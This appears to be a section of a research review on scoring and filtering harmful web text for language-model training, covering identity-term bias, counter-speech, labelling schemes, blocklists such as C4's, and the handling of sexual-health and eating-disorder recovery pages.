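The words that a reply shares with its target are the words a classifier has most reason to treat as signs of hate. A classifier learns from labelled comments how strongly each feature of a text goes with the hateful label. Suppose that 5% of the training comments are hateful, about the proportion in the tweets that Röttger and colleagues used, and that the name of a certain group occurs in 30% of the hateful comments and 3% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a comment with the name in it is hateful is

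$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.03} \approx 0.34$$

The name alone raises the probability from 5% to 34%. If the comment also contains "scum", which is twenty times as common in hateful comments as in harmless ones, treating the two words as independent evidence raises it to 91%. The rest of a denunciation would have to be more than ten times as common in harmless comments as in hateful ones to bring the probability below one half. The classifier could learn that "deeply hurtful" is so much more common in harmless comments only if its training data included many denunciations labelled harmless. Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but they learn from the same statistics.

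These statistics depend on how researchers collected the comments. Researchers often find hateful posts by searching for words that occur in them, so harmless uses of those words are rare in these collections. A few prolific authors can also distort a collection. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, describe a well-known set in which one author had written 70% of the sexist tweets and one author 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on such a set may learn those authors' favorite topics.

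Researchers call the result identity-term bias, meaning that the name of a group raises a text's harm score whatever the text says about the group. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. The worst case was Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 short texts about Jewish people from a partly machine-written dataset. Half of the texts were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. The researchers conclude that all five services are too strict with counter-speech, but the false positive rates they report cover all kinds of harmless posts, not only counter-speech. Those rates also vary greatly with the material. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments in a collection of fairly long ones and 42.3% in a collection of short posts.

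GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also flagged the replies that Gligorić and colleagues studied at different rates depending on the group being defended. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people, 4.8% of those that defended Muslims and 0.8% of those that defended migrants. (Its 9.1% for people of colour appears to be one flagged reply out of eleven.) GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates followed a similar order, and it recognised 98% of the hateful statements about Jewish people but only 54% of those about migrants. Part of the difference may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging any text about some groups, and a developer who raised the threshold for every group would miss even more hate against migrants. But the pattern doesn't hold for disabled people, since GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 96% of the hate against them and flagged only 4% of the replies that defended them.

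For misinformation, the subject of a reply had a similar effect. The researchers compared the words in replies that GPT-4 flagged with those in replies it passed. "Vaccine", "gene", "therapy" and "mRNA" were typical of the flagged replies, while "fake", "lies", "lying" and "misleading" were typical of the others. GPT-4 apparently needed strong disagreement to recognise a reply as counter-speech. "Please" was the word most typical of the flagged replies, so a polite correction that explained how the vaccine works was more likely to be flagged than one that called the claim a lie. This is unfortunate because *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, defines counter-speech as informed and non-aggressive.

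Scoring is harder without quotation marks, which are the plainest sign that words belong to somebody else. In this experiment, however, GPT-4 flagged replies more often when they contained quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues found that it flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate that had them, probably two out of seven, and 7.2% of those that did not. They suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language, because the marks let them distance themselves from it. For misinformation the figures were 25.0% and 9.8%, with apparently twenty replies containing quotation marks. A developer can at least conclude that a rule exempting text in quotation marks would miss many mentions and give propagandists an easy way to avoid being flagged.

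### Whether newer scorers make the error less often

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) looks at misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin script. Yadav and Bhardwaj generated 163 pairs of sentences from templates. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence says that somebody called a woman a slur, and the other says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. They count a pair as correct only if the classifier labels both sentences correctly, so a classifier that flags every sentence containing a slur gets no credit.

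Yadav and Bhardwaj trained five simple classifiers with the slurs hidden, so the classifiers could use only the surrounding words. On the 72 pairs with slurs, the best classifier labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. They describe this as a failure on counter-speech, but their breakdown shows that this classifier flagged none of the condemnations and missed 14 of the 72 insults. The expected error appeared on the whole set, which also contained misogyny without slurs and harmless sentences about women. The best classifier wrongly flagged 32% of the condemnations in that test.

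A leading large language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly. The researchers disclose that the model had also helped to write the test, whose sentences are clean and formulaic, and they call its score an optimistic ceiling. The score shows that such a model can distinguish use from mention in easy sentences, as the results for GPT-4 had already suggested.

Reclaimed slurs are much harder to classify. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the group it targets had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and the majority of annotators ranged from slightly below chance to weak across the three slurs (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30), and was lowest for the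 slur reclaimed in Black communities. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have outperformed most of the systems. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, although its makers designed it for requests to chatbots.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. With these definitions, the labels from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed more with the annotators' judgments, while those from Llama 3 and WildChat agreed less. ShieldGemma, a moderation model, improved the most, but largely by becoming more lenient. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

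Definitions probably helped more in the experiment on replies because the opposition in a rebuttal is usually clear from the text. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which a post often doesn't reveal. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. A developer scoring web pages can't assume that, and a better prompt won't provide the missing information.

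So the error has probably shrunk for scorers that are large language models, at least where the text makes its opposition clear. The evidence is that GPT-4 outperformed older classifiers on a small sample and got a perfect score on a test it had helped to write. The general models that Chance and Chang tested date from 2024 or earlier, and none of these experiments gives an independent result for a leading model of 2026. Developers who filter a corpus with an older comment classifier get none of this improvement.

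### Counter-speech that harasses

Some counter-speech is abusive, as when people who answer hateful posts threaten the author, publish the author's address or bring others to join in. People also choose whom to answer, and Gligorić and colleagues cite research in which Twitter users preferentially fact-checked posts by their political opponents. The researchers concede that their remedy could let through harmful text that takes the form of counter-speech. A critic could conclude that scorers should give replies no special treatment.

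Counting only non-aggressive replies as counter-speech doesn't help a scorer, which must still distinguish them from aggressive ones. TikTok's rules make the same division by exempting "non-harassing counter speech" from a ban on retaliatory harassment, and its moderators must decide which replies qualify.

The objection does succeed against a rule that exempts a whole text because it opposes hate. Suppose the neighbour's rebuttal ends by telling readers where the pamphleteer's children go to school and urging them to wait at the gate. The page opposes the expulsion but incites a different harm. The prompts that Gligorić and colleagues used would be risky here, because they tell the model that a text quoting hate to oppose it is not hateful, and a model might apply that to the final paragraph too. A safer instruction would exempt only the quoted words and have the model judge the neighbour's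 own words by the usual definitions. Only her last paragraph would then fail, and a developer who can mask or remove single passages could keep the rest.

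## Labelling schemes that separate stance from topic

The neighbour's rebuttal needs two judgments, one about the words she quotes and one about her own. Annotators can teach a classifier to separate the two only if they have a label for the difference. If the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", they have to choose one for her page, and they may disagree about which. Several research groups have added labels for text that deals with a harm without supporting it.

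### Four schemes

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling scheme behind OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies the text that people send to language models and the text that the models write. The scheme has five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Within hate, H2 covers threats and calls for violence, H1 covers derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements, and H0.b covers hate speech in context, such as a quotation that the writer comments on. H0.b counts as harmless, as do V0, for neutral depictions of violence in context, and S0, for text such as medical or sex education material. Self-harm has no harmless subcategory, and a "graphic description" of self-harm gets the harmful label whatever the author's stance.

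The finished classifier returns scores only for the five categories and the three most severe subcategories. A history of lynching and a bread recipe should both score low, so a developer can't use the scores to find the history and treat it separately.

*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset, which contains about 25,000 labelled Reddit posts and comments. Its labels divide abuse by target, which can be an identity (such as ethnicity or religion), an affiliation (such as a party or occupation) or a person. They divide text without abuse into counter-speech, non-hateful uses of slurs, and neutral text. Annotators read each thread in order, highlighted the words that justified each label and recorded whether they had needed earlier comments to decide. *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*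 (2020) covers only slurs but classifies their use in more detail, with four main categories and 12 subcategories.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. An encyclopedia's history of riots is topical for hate and violence, whereas a page that promotes ethnic hatred is toxic. For ideological harm, an article on why some people believe that the earth is flat is topical, and health disinformation is toxic.

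Maini and colleagues give the full rubric for their scale from 0 to 5 in an appendix. A page scores 1 for mild swearing or a mention of alcohol, and 2 for "brief, indirect mentions of political, religious beliefs, or controversial topics". It scores 3 for stereotypes, but also for "brief mentions of weaponry, self-harm, or crimes without detailed descriptions". It scores 4 for encouraging violence, and for "extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, or detailed references to illegal activities". It scores 5 for "hate speech, violent threats, or calls to action against individuals or groups", and for instruction in harmful acts. The scorer must assign the highest score that applies.

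Under the rubric, the scorer should consider context and tone, but there is no exemption for news, teaching or fiction. The rubric's stated purpose is to judge whether a text is appropriate for the public, schools or general audiences. It is similar to an age rating for films, which can reasonably depend on subject matter, but a rating of who should read a page is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

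The table applies the four schemes to the village documents. The labels follow from the written definitions, assuming that the pamphlet attacks the families for their origin. A classifier trained on one of these schemes might assign different labels.

| | Markov and colleagues | Vidgen and colleagues | *Towards Safer Pretraining* | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for | Text to and from language models | Reddit threads | Web pages | Web pages |
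| Labels for harmless text about hate | H0.b, V0 | Counter-speech, non-hateful slur, neutral | Topical | None |
| Pamphlet | H2 | Abuse of an identity | Toxic | 5 |
| News report | H0.b, V0 | Neutral | Topical | 3 to 5 |
| Court judgment | H0.b | Counter-speech | Topical | 4 or 5 |
| Rebuttal | H0.b | Counter-speech | Topical | 2 to 5 |
| Historian's edition | H0.b or H2 | Unclear | Topical or toxic | 5 |
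| Novel | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 3 to 5 |
| Testimony | H0.b, V0 | Neutral | Topical | 3 to 5 |
| Friendly letter | Harassment | Abuse of an identity | Toxic | 5 |

The last column gives ranges because the quoted sentence is a call to action against a group, and a scorer that counts quotations has to give a 5 to every document that repeats it. The historian's edition is hard to label under the other schemes because they don't specify how much commentary makes a reprint harmless. None of them has a label for fiction, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence such as "I will kill you" may be acceptable in fiction.

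The friendly letter is labelled harmful in every column because the definitions cover more than vocabulary. Under the Reddit scheme, threatening language includes encouraging people to exclude a group socially, which the letter does by suggesting that nobody sell the families bread. OpenAI's harassment category includes text that makes harassment more likely. A classifier might still fail to detect the harm in the letter.

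### Agreeing on the labels and learning them

People find some of these labels hard to apply. Two trained annotators labelled each Reddit entry independently, and Vidgen and colleagues report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.583. Agreement was highest for non-hateful slurs (0.754) and lowest for counter-speech (0.267). The researchers say agreement on counter-speech was low because such comments were rare, which gave the annotators little practice, and because it was often hard to tell whether a comment opposed abuse or quietly supported it. The annotators and an expert then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a label.

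Classifiers did worse still. The researchers measured them by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

BERT, trained on these labels, reached an F1 of 0.902 for neutral entries, 0.455 for abuse of an identity and only 0.091 for counter-speech. The task was difficult because the dataset contains only 220 counter-speech labels and the researchers gave BERT each comment without its thread, which the annotators had needed for every one of those labels. A rebuttal on a web page usually quotes or describes what it opposes, so a classifier that processes the whole page has more context.

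Correct labels can also produce a classifier that reacts to the topic. Markov and colleagues found that an early version of theirs could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. They had used test cases from HateCheck as training data. Of the 21 that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful, so the classifier could do well on them by treating the phrase as a sign of hate. One of the four harmless examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail.

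To correct a similar problem with the names of groups, the researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a group or an object, such as a black blanket. Adding about 69,000 of these examples raised the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is a perfect score. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.843.

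In another test, they kept deleting words from training examples as long as the classifier still gave a high score. The examples shrank from 722 characters to 16 on average. The researchers inferred that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and took this as evidence that the classifier had learned the right features. The result is less reassuring about stance, because if 16 characters are enough for a high score, a page that quotes such a fragment to condemn it will pass only if its other words lower the score.

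### Testing the topical and toxic labels

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, tested its scheme on whole web pages. From a million random Common Crawl pages, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out about 50,000 with any connection to the five harms. The test set of 491 pages combined a sample of these, chosen by topic, with some unrelated pages.

They had checked the first step on about 200 pages, and GPT-4o missed none. But they found those pages by searching the web for the topics in their scheme, so the pages probably named their subjects openly. The friendly letter might not have been included in the 50,000.

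Two experts with more than five years' experience each labelled the 491 pages independently, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the labels were distributed among the pages at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If random labels would disagree on 50 pages in 100, an alpha of 0.77 corresponds to disagreement on 11 or 12. Klaus Krippendorff recommended 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so the labels are usable but not beyond dispute. The paper doesn't make clear whether the figure dates from before or after the discussions.

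The researchers then wrote a second prompt for GPT-4o, with definitions, examples and a request to reason step by step. Against the experts' labels, GPT-4o with this prompt identified toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 (F1 0.83), compared with 0.80 and 0.51 (F1 0.63) for Perspective. The GPT-4o scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers describe refining the prompt to improve results on this evaluation set, although they also mention a separate development set.

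The gap between the two scorers comes almost entirely from recall. For every 100 toxic pages in the test set, the prompt wrongly flagged about 12 other pages and Perspective about 13. The researchers note that Perspective's makers trained it mainly to detect hate, sexual content and bias, so it misses many pages about fraud or disinformation. The comparison shows that the prompt covers more harms, but it provides little evidence that the prompt is better at sparing pages that only discuss a harm, except that the prompt kept its false positives down while catching many more toxic pages.

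GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so the researchers used it to label three million and trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 of them. HarmFormer is a modified Longformer, a language model for long texts. It processes up to 1,024 tokens and labels the text safe, topical or toxic for each of the five harms. Unlike OpenAI's classifier, it returns the label for harmless discussion to developers. The table gives the F1 for toxic pages.

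| Harm | Toxic pages in the experts' test set | Prompt, against the experts | HarmFormer, against the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The labels in HarmFormer's test set came from the prompt, so its score of 0.85 measures how closely it matches GPT-4o and is not an improvement on the prompt's 0.83. If HarmFormer and GPT-4o both label a news report as propaganda, the test scores that as correct.

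Both scorers did best on sexual content, where pornography and clinical advice use different words. They did much worse on ideological harm and on hate and violence, where a propagandist and a historian may use the same words. For hate and violence, HarmFormer had a recall of 0.44 and a precision of 0.59, so it missed more than half of the toxic pages, and about four in ten of the pages it flagged were not toxic.

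Most of HarmFormer's false positives were "reporting" pages, the researchers' term for pages that report an incident or a hateful statement with no intent to justify it. The news report from the village is a typical example. GPT-4o also confused these pages with toxic ones, and the researchers attribute the prompt's low figures for hate and violence to this confusion. HarmFormer learned from the resulting labels, and the researchers describe no human correction of them.

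The researchers also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short labelled texts that OpenAI had published with its moderation scheme, where it reached a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.73. Perspective had a higher precision, 0.82, but a lower F1, 0.66. Some of HarmFormer's decline from 0.85 may reflect differences between the two labelling schemes rather than errors.

### Precision when discussion outnumbers propaganda

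Toxic pages make up an estimated 2.11% of C4 and topical pages 6.81%, based on GPT-4o's labels on the three million pages. In FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, the figures are 3.9% and 10.63%. Pages about harm are about three times as common as pages that promote it, so a scorer that reacts to the topic will make many mistakes even if it is usually right about topical pages.

Suppose that a scorer catches a share $r$ of toxic pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of topical ones. If $t$ and $p$ are the shares of toxic and topical pages in the corpus, and the scorer never flags a safe page, its precision is

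$$\frac{rt}{rt + fp}$$

For a scorer that catches 80% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 20% of topical ones, the result on C4 is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 2.11}{0.8 \times 2.11 + 0.2 \times 6.81} \approx 0.55$$

Nearly half of the flagged pages would only discuss a harm. The table gives the same scorer's precision on three corpora, for all five harms and for hate and violence alone. The last column is approximate because the paper rounds the small underlying shares to a tenth of a percentage point.

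| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Precision, all harms | Precision, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.44% | 83% | 40% |
| C4 | 2.11% | 6.81% | 55% | 30% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.63% | 59% | 26% |

The scorer is the same in every row, but its precision is lower on C4 and FineWeb because earlier filters had changed the mix of pages. Keyword lists had removed much of the pornography, which makes up over half of the toxic pages in the raw crawl. The researchers also found that the filtered corpora had fewer shopping sites and more news, health and law pages, where discussion of harm is common. A developer who measures a scorer's precision on raw web pages will overestimate its precision on pages that have already been filtered.

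If the scorer also flagged 1% of the safe pages in C4, its precision there would fall from 55% to 43%. To reach 90% precision, it could wrongly flag only about 3% of topical pages, even if it flagged no safe pages.

The prompt's precision of 0.87 would also be lower on the web, because the experts' test set contained a much larger share of toxic pages. If each page in that set had at most one label and all the prompt's false positives were topical, the prompt wrongly flagged about 9% of topical pages. At that rate, its precision on C4 would be about 0.72. The estimates of how common each type is also depend on the prompt. If GPT-4o mistakes some reports for propaganda, propaganda is less common than the table shows and the real precision is lower.

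### Over-scoring on the 0 to 5 scale

The problem can also affect pages that have nothing to do with harm. Maini and colleagues tried several small language models with their rubric before choosing one. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

One of these pages describes a computer science student's robotic sunglasses, which lower a shade when the sun is too bright. The article opens with a joke that the earth will soon end in a "merciful ball of fire" and calls the sun a glowing ball that sends radiation at anyone who goes outside. Llama 3.1 8B scored the page 4, with the stated reason "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Llama model gave a page of rainfall forecasts a 3 for financial advice and harmful activity, and a small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity.

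The output format may have contributed. The Llama models had often failed to follow the required answer format, so the researchers began the answer for them, which left no room for reasoning beforehand. The rubric's template also puts the score before the reason, so a model that follows it has to choose a number before justifying it.

The sunglasses score did not come from the final scorer, which combined Qwen 2.5 7B with a classifier. But Maini and colleagues report that this combination also gave too many pages a score above 0. (Training only on the pages that scored 0 later made their model more compliant with harmful requests than training on everything.)

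Their classifier may also have had little opportunity to learn about stance. To give it more harmful examples, the researchers added 9,000 from 4chan (an anonymous forum), a collection of machine-written hate and Jigsaw's comments. They added another 30,000, mostly harmless, from FineWeb. A classifier trained on this mixture can label many examples correctly just by telling forum posts from web pages.

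### Classifiers that follow a written policy

When developers change a scheme, for example by adding a label for fiction, they usually have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier. A classifier that takes the policy as part of its input, such as a language model given a rubric, avoids this.

*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) was an early step in this direction. It breaks a moderation policy into intents and slots, terms from dialogue systems, where an intent is what somebody wants to do and a slot is a detail such as a date or a place. Annotators marked these parts in 3,535 posts, and a classifier trained on them can identify the words that meet each part of a rule. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small, steerable language model for labelling content.

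The prompt in *Towards Safer Pretraining* is also a written policy, which the researchers gave to other models. On the experts' 491 pages, its F1 for toxic pages fell from 0.83 with GPT-4o to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B. A distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the toxic pages. The researchers expected a decline because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. They also tested Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, on OpenAI's short texts. Written definitions raised its F1 from 0.66 to 0.68, and two examples for each category raised it to 0.70.

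These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may follow a policy better. A developer should still test a policy with the model that will do the scoring, since the same definitions gave such different results. The policy also has to resolve the cases the four schemes leave open. For example, a model can't apply a rule about reprinted propaganda consistently unless the rule states how much commentary is enough.

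### Intent and visible stance

*Towards Safer Pretraining* describes its labels as depending on intent, which annotators can only infer from the text. Even careful readers can infer it wrongly. Vidgen and colleagues describe a comment in the Reddit data that begins by calling the US senator Bernie Sanders "a garbage human being", though the rest of the comment shows that it is ironic. They also mention the phrase "orange man bad", which looks like an attack on Donald Trump but mocks his opponents. Readers can't tell this from the phrase itself and have to know how people use it. Vidgen and colleagues report that they recognised such cases only after repeated reviews and group discussion.

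Sometimes the information needed to label a comment is elsewhere in the conversation. If one user writes that he wants to shoot members of some group and another replies "Go do it!", the reply is incitement, but a reader needs the first comment to recognise it. Between 25% and 32% of the abuse labels in the dataset depended on earlier comments. BERT, which had no access to those comments, found 60.1% of the identity-directed abuse that annotators could recognise from the entry alone, and 25.3% of what they could not.

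These difficulties matter less to a developer sorting training data than to a moderator deciding whether to punish a user. The moderator needs to know what the author meant. A language model is trained only on the text, so it learns the same thing from two identical pages even if a historian published one and an admirer of the pamphleteer published the other. The developer can therefore label visible stance instead of intent, meaning the attitude to the harm that a careful reader would infer from the page alone.

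One objection is that intentions can affect a corpus through the choice of documents. The admirer's website might reprint fifty pamphlets against the families and none of the replies. Each reprint would look like the historian's, and the bias would appear only across the whole site. A developer could check for this by looking at many pages from the same site together, but none of the four schemes provides for that.

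Stance can be hard to judge even when it is visible in the text. One example text in *Towards Safer Pretraining* reports that a Dr. Hans Hertel published findings in 1987 that microwaves change DNA and can lead to cancer, and adds that he "also found" microwaved food to be less nutritious. GPT-4o labelled it topical, presumably because it attributes the claims to somebody. But "found", unlike "claimed", commits the writer to the claim, so the text presents the claims as true. Another text in the same set, which reports what "a recent study demonstrated" about the dangers of vaccines, was labelled toxic.

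A developer could ask annotators to highlight the words that show the author's stance, as the Reddit annotators did for their labels, and let them mark the stance as unclear. None of the four schemes has a label for unclear stance. Such a label would suit the historian's edition if the note gives only the pamphlet's date and printer. The developer could then decide how to treat these pages without first calling them propaganda or scholarship.

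## Medical, sexual health, recovery and harm-reduction text

A label for unclear stance would do little to help score a clinic's leaflet on gonorrhoea, because the leaflet's stance is obvious. But the leaflet has to name the organs the disease infects and the acts that pass it on, and pornographers use the same words. Similarly, a poison centre's page names drugs and amounts, as a dealer's does, and a former patient's account of an eating disorder describes habits that other people recommend to each other online. Euphemisms wouldn't solve the problem, because a leaflet has to name the act to explain how readers can protect themselves.

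### What the blocklist removed from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, provides the most detailed evidence of how a word list affects such pages. Shutterstock created the list to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words as people type, a use in which wrongly blocking a harmless word did little harm. Google's developers used it to delete whole documents from C4.

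The word list reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably in part because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Long texts such as medical reviews and court judgments would therefore be more likely to be removed.

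Dodge and colleagues clustered a random sample of 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary. They gave each word in a document a TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere, and then used k-means to assign each document to the nearest of 50 cluster centres. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

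The audit gives no percentage for medical or legal pages. Some of the clusters outside the 31% corresponded to hate speech, so the remaining 69% were not all harmless. A cluster is only a set of documents with similar words, so a sex educator's page could easily end up in a sexual cluster.

For pages about minorities, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

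$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})}$$

A value of zero means that mentioning a group does not change a document's chance of removal. Of the terms the researchers checked for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, those for sexual orientation had the highest values. The researchers read a sample of 50 documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. However, most of the pages in the sample were offensive or sexual, so a developer who exempted these words would let in much of the text the list was meant to remove.

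The list also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets and may have mislabelled some web pages, but the gap is large. The list affected even the vocabulary of T5, the model for which Google made C4. T5's English word pieces come from the filtered text, so it can split "sex" into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora.

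### What later corpora did with the list

Some developers kept C4's word list. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the makers of mC4, a multilingual version of C4, did. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes using C4's rules to remove documents with "toxic words" from one part of its web text. Dolma's developers used classifiers for hate and sexual content, but *Dolma* (2024) lists C4 as one of the corpus's parts, so the gaps the list left in C4 may persist in Dolma.

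Other projects replaced the rule that one listed word is enough to remove a document. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that the ROOTS corpus, used to train the BLOOM model, left out texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. eBay's *LiLiuM* (2024) kept documents with fewer than five matches to the list. That threshold spares a news item that mentions sex once, but it may remove a leaflet on safer sex that uses the word in every paragraph. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) compiled its own list of 36,289 words, dropped many that would delete too much, and added classifiers for toxicity and pornography to catch what the shorter list missed.

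Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, dropped word rules for page text because they can easily block medical and legal pages. They filtered adult sites by address instead, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the URL. They found that common URL blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) adopts several of C4's filters, such as those against curly brackets and placeholder text, but doesn't name C4's word list among them. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes using a URL blocklist to filter adult content. A URL filter keeps or removes a whole site, so it can keep a clinic's site that uses frank language, but it can't separate the good and bad pages of a large forum.

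### Frank pages about sex

A sexual health page can be explicit without aiming to arouse its readers, and a scorer has to infer that aim from the text. The sentence "Gonorrhoea can infect the throat after oral sex, often without symptoms, so ask for a throat swab" shares the phrase "oral sex" with many pornographic captions, but the rest of it is about an infection and what to do about it, whereas a caption describes performers. A classifier that uses the surrounding text as well as the phrase can learn this difference. The two scorers in *Towards Safer Pretraining* did better on sexual content than on hate or ideological harm.

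Clinical leaflets are mainly a problem for word lists and for classifiers trained on short comments. Pages with two purposes are harder to score. A guide for gay men may discuss pleasure as well as infection, and an advice columnist may answer an explicit letter explicitly. *Towards Safer Pretraining* classes "clinical sexual health resources" and "consent-focused relationship education" as topical, but a cheerful, detailed guide may fit neither description. If annotators treat a clinical tone as the sign of a harmless page, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to remove health advice written in the words its readers use.

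### Recovery writing and pro-disorder communities

People recovering from an eating disorder and people who encourage one both write about weight, food, hunger and hiding. Online communities that present anorexia as a way of life, often called "pro-ana", exchange encouragement and techniques. Recovery communities discuss the same behaviour in order to stop it. The difference is in what the writer recommends:

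- "I skipped meals for two years and lost most of my friends."
- "Skipping meals gets easier, and you find out who your friends are."

A word list that matched "skipping meals" would treat recovery writing and pro-disorder writing alike. It could even do worse than chance, because the two communities respond differently to filters. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, a period in which the platform blocked searches for several pro-disorder tags. They found that members invented misspelled versions of the tags, which became more elaborate over time, and that the groups using them showed 15–30% more participation and support. Recovery writers have less reason to misspell, so a blocklist of correctly spelled terms can remove their pages and miss the pro-disorder ones.

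People who write about recovery sometimes deliberately make their posts resemble pro-anorexia content. Elad Yom-Tov and colleagues compared pro-recovery and pro-anorexia users on the photo site Flickr in 2012 and found that both groups described their pictures in similar words, so their pictures appeared in the same searches. Tags are therefore poor training labels, even though they are the cheapest to collect.

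Blogs are also hard to label because recovery can take years. In *Recovery Amid Pro-Anorexia* (2016), Chancellor, Tanushree Mitra and Munmun De Choudhury studied over 68 million posts by more than 10,000 Tumblr users who identified themselves as having anorexia. Using survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event occurs, they estimated that only half would show signs of recovery after four years. Over that time, one blog can contain both pro-anorexia and recovery writing, and a single post can express both the wish to recover and the fear of gaining weight. A label for the whole blog would be wrong about many of its posts.

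A page about an eating disorder can be unsafe even when its writer clearly opposes the illness. In a memoir, a woman who regrets her anorexia may list her lowest weight, her daily calories and the tricks that fooled her parents, and a reader who is ill can use these details. Beat, a British eating disorder charity, asks journalists to leave out such numbers for this reason. A developer could mask the numbers and tricks and keep the account of recovery, so that a model could still learn how people describe getting better.

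### Tests on live conversations

Recent tests of safety classifiers on self-harm come mostly from chat services, where errors matter for different reasons than they do in scoring training documents. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines 20,000 real sessions with a mental health chatbot called Ash. A language model judge marked sessions that possibly involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the service's classifier had already caught most of them. Clinicians reviewed about 340 that the classifier had not caught and confirmed 80. Those 80 matter to a crisis service whatever the speaker's attitude to self-harm.

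The study counts three of the 80 as failures of the whole system because the chatbot didn't follow its full protocol. After one, the user wrote that the chatbot had helped her with an urge to cut herself that morning. A crisis service should check on her, but in a training corpus the same words would be a short recovery story, and a document harm scorer would be right to pass them.

*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service missed 4.9% of messages from perpetrators but 36.4% of reports by third parties of ongoing harm. Missing those reports is a serious weakness for a platform that relies on bystanders, but a developer sorting training documents might welcome it, because a bystander's report discusses a harm without endorsing it.

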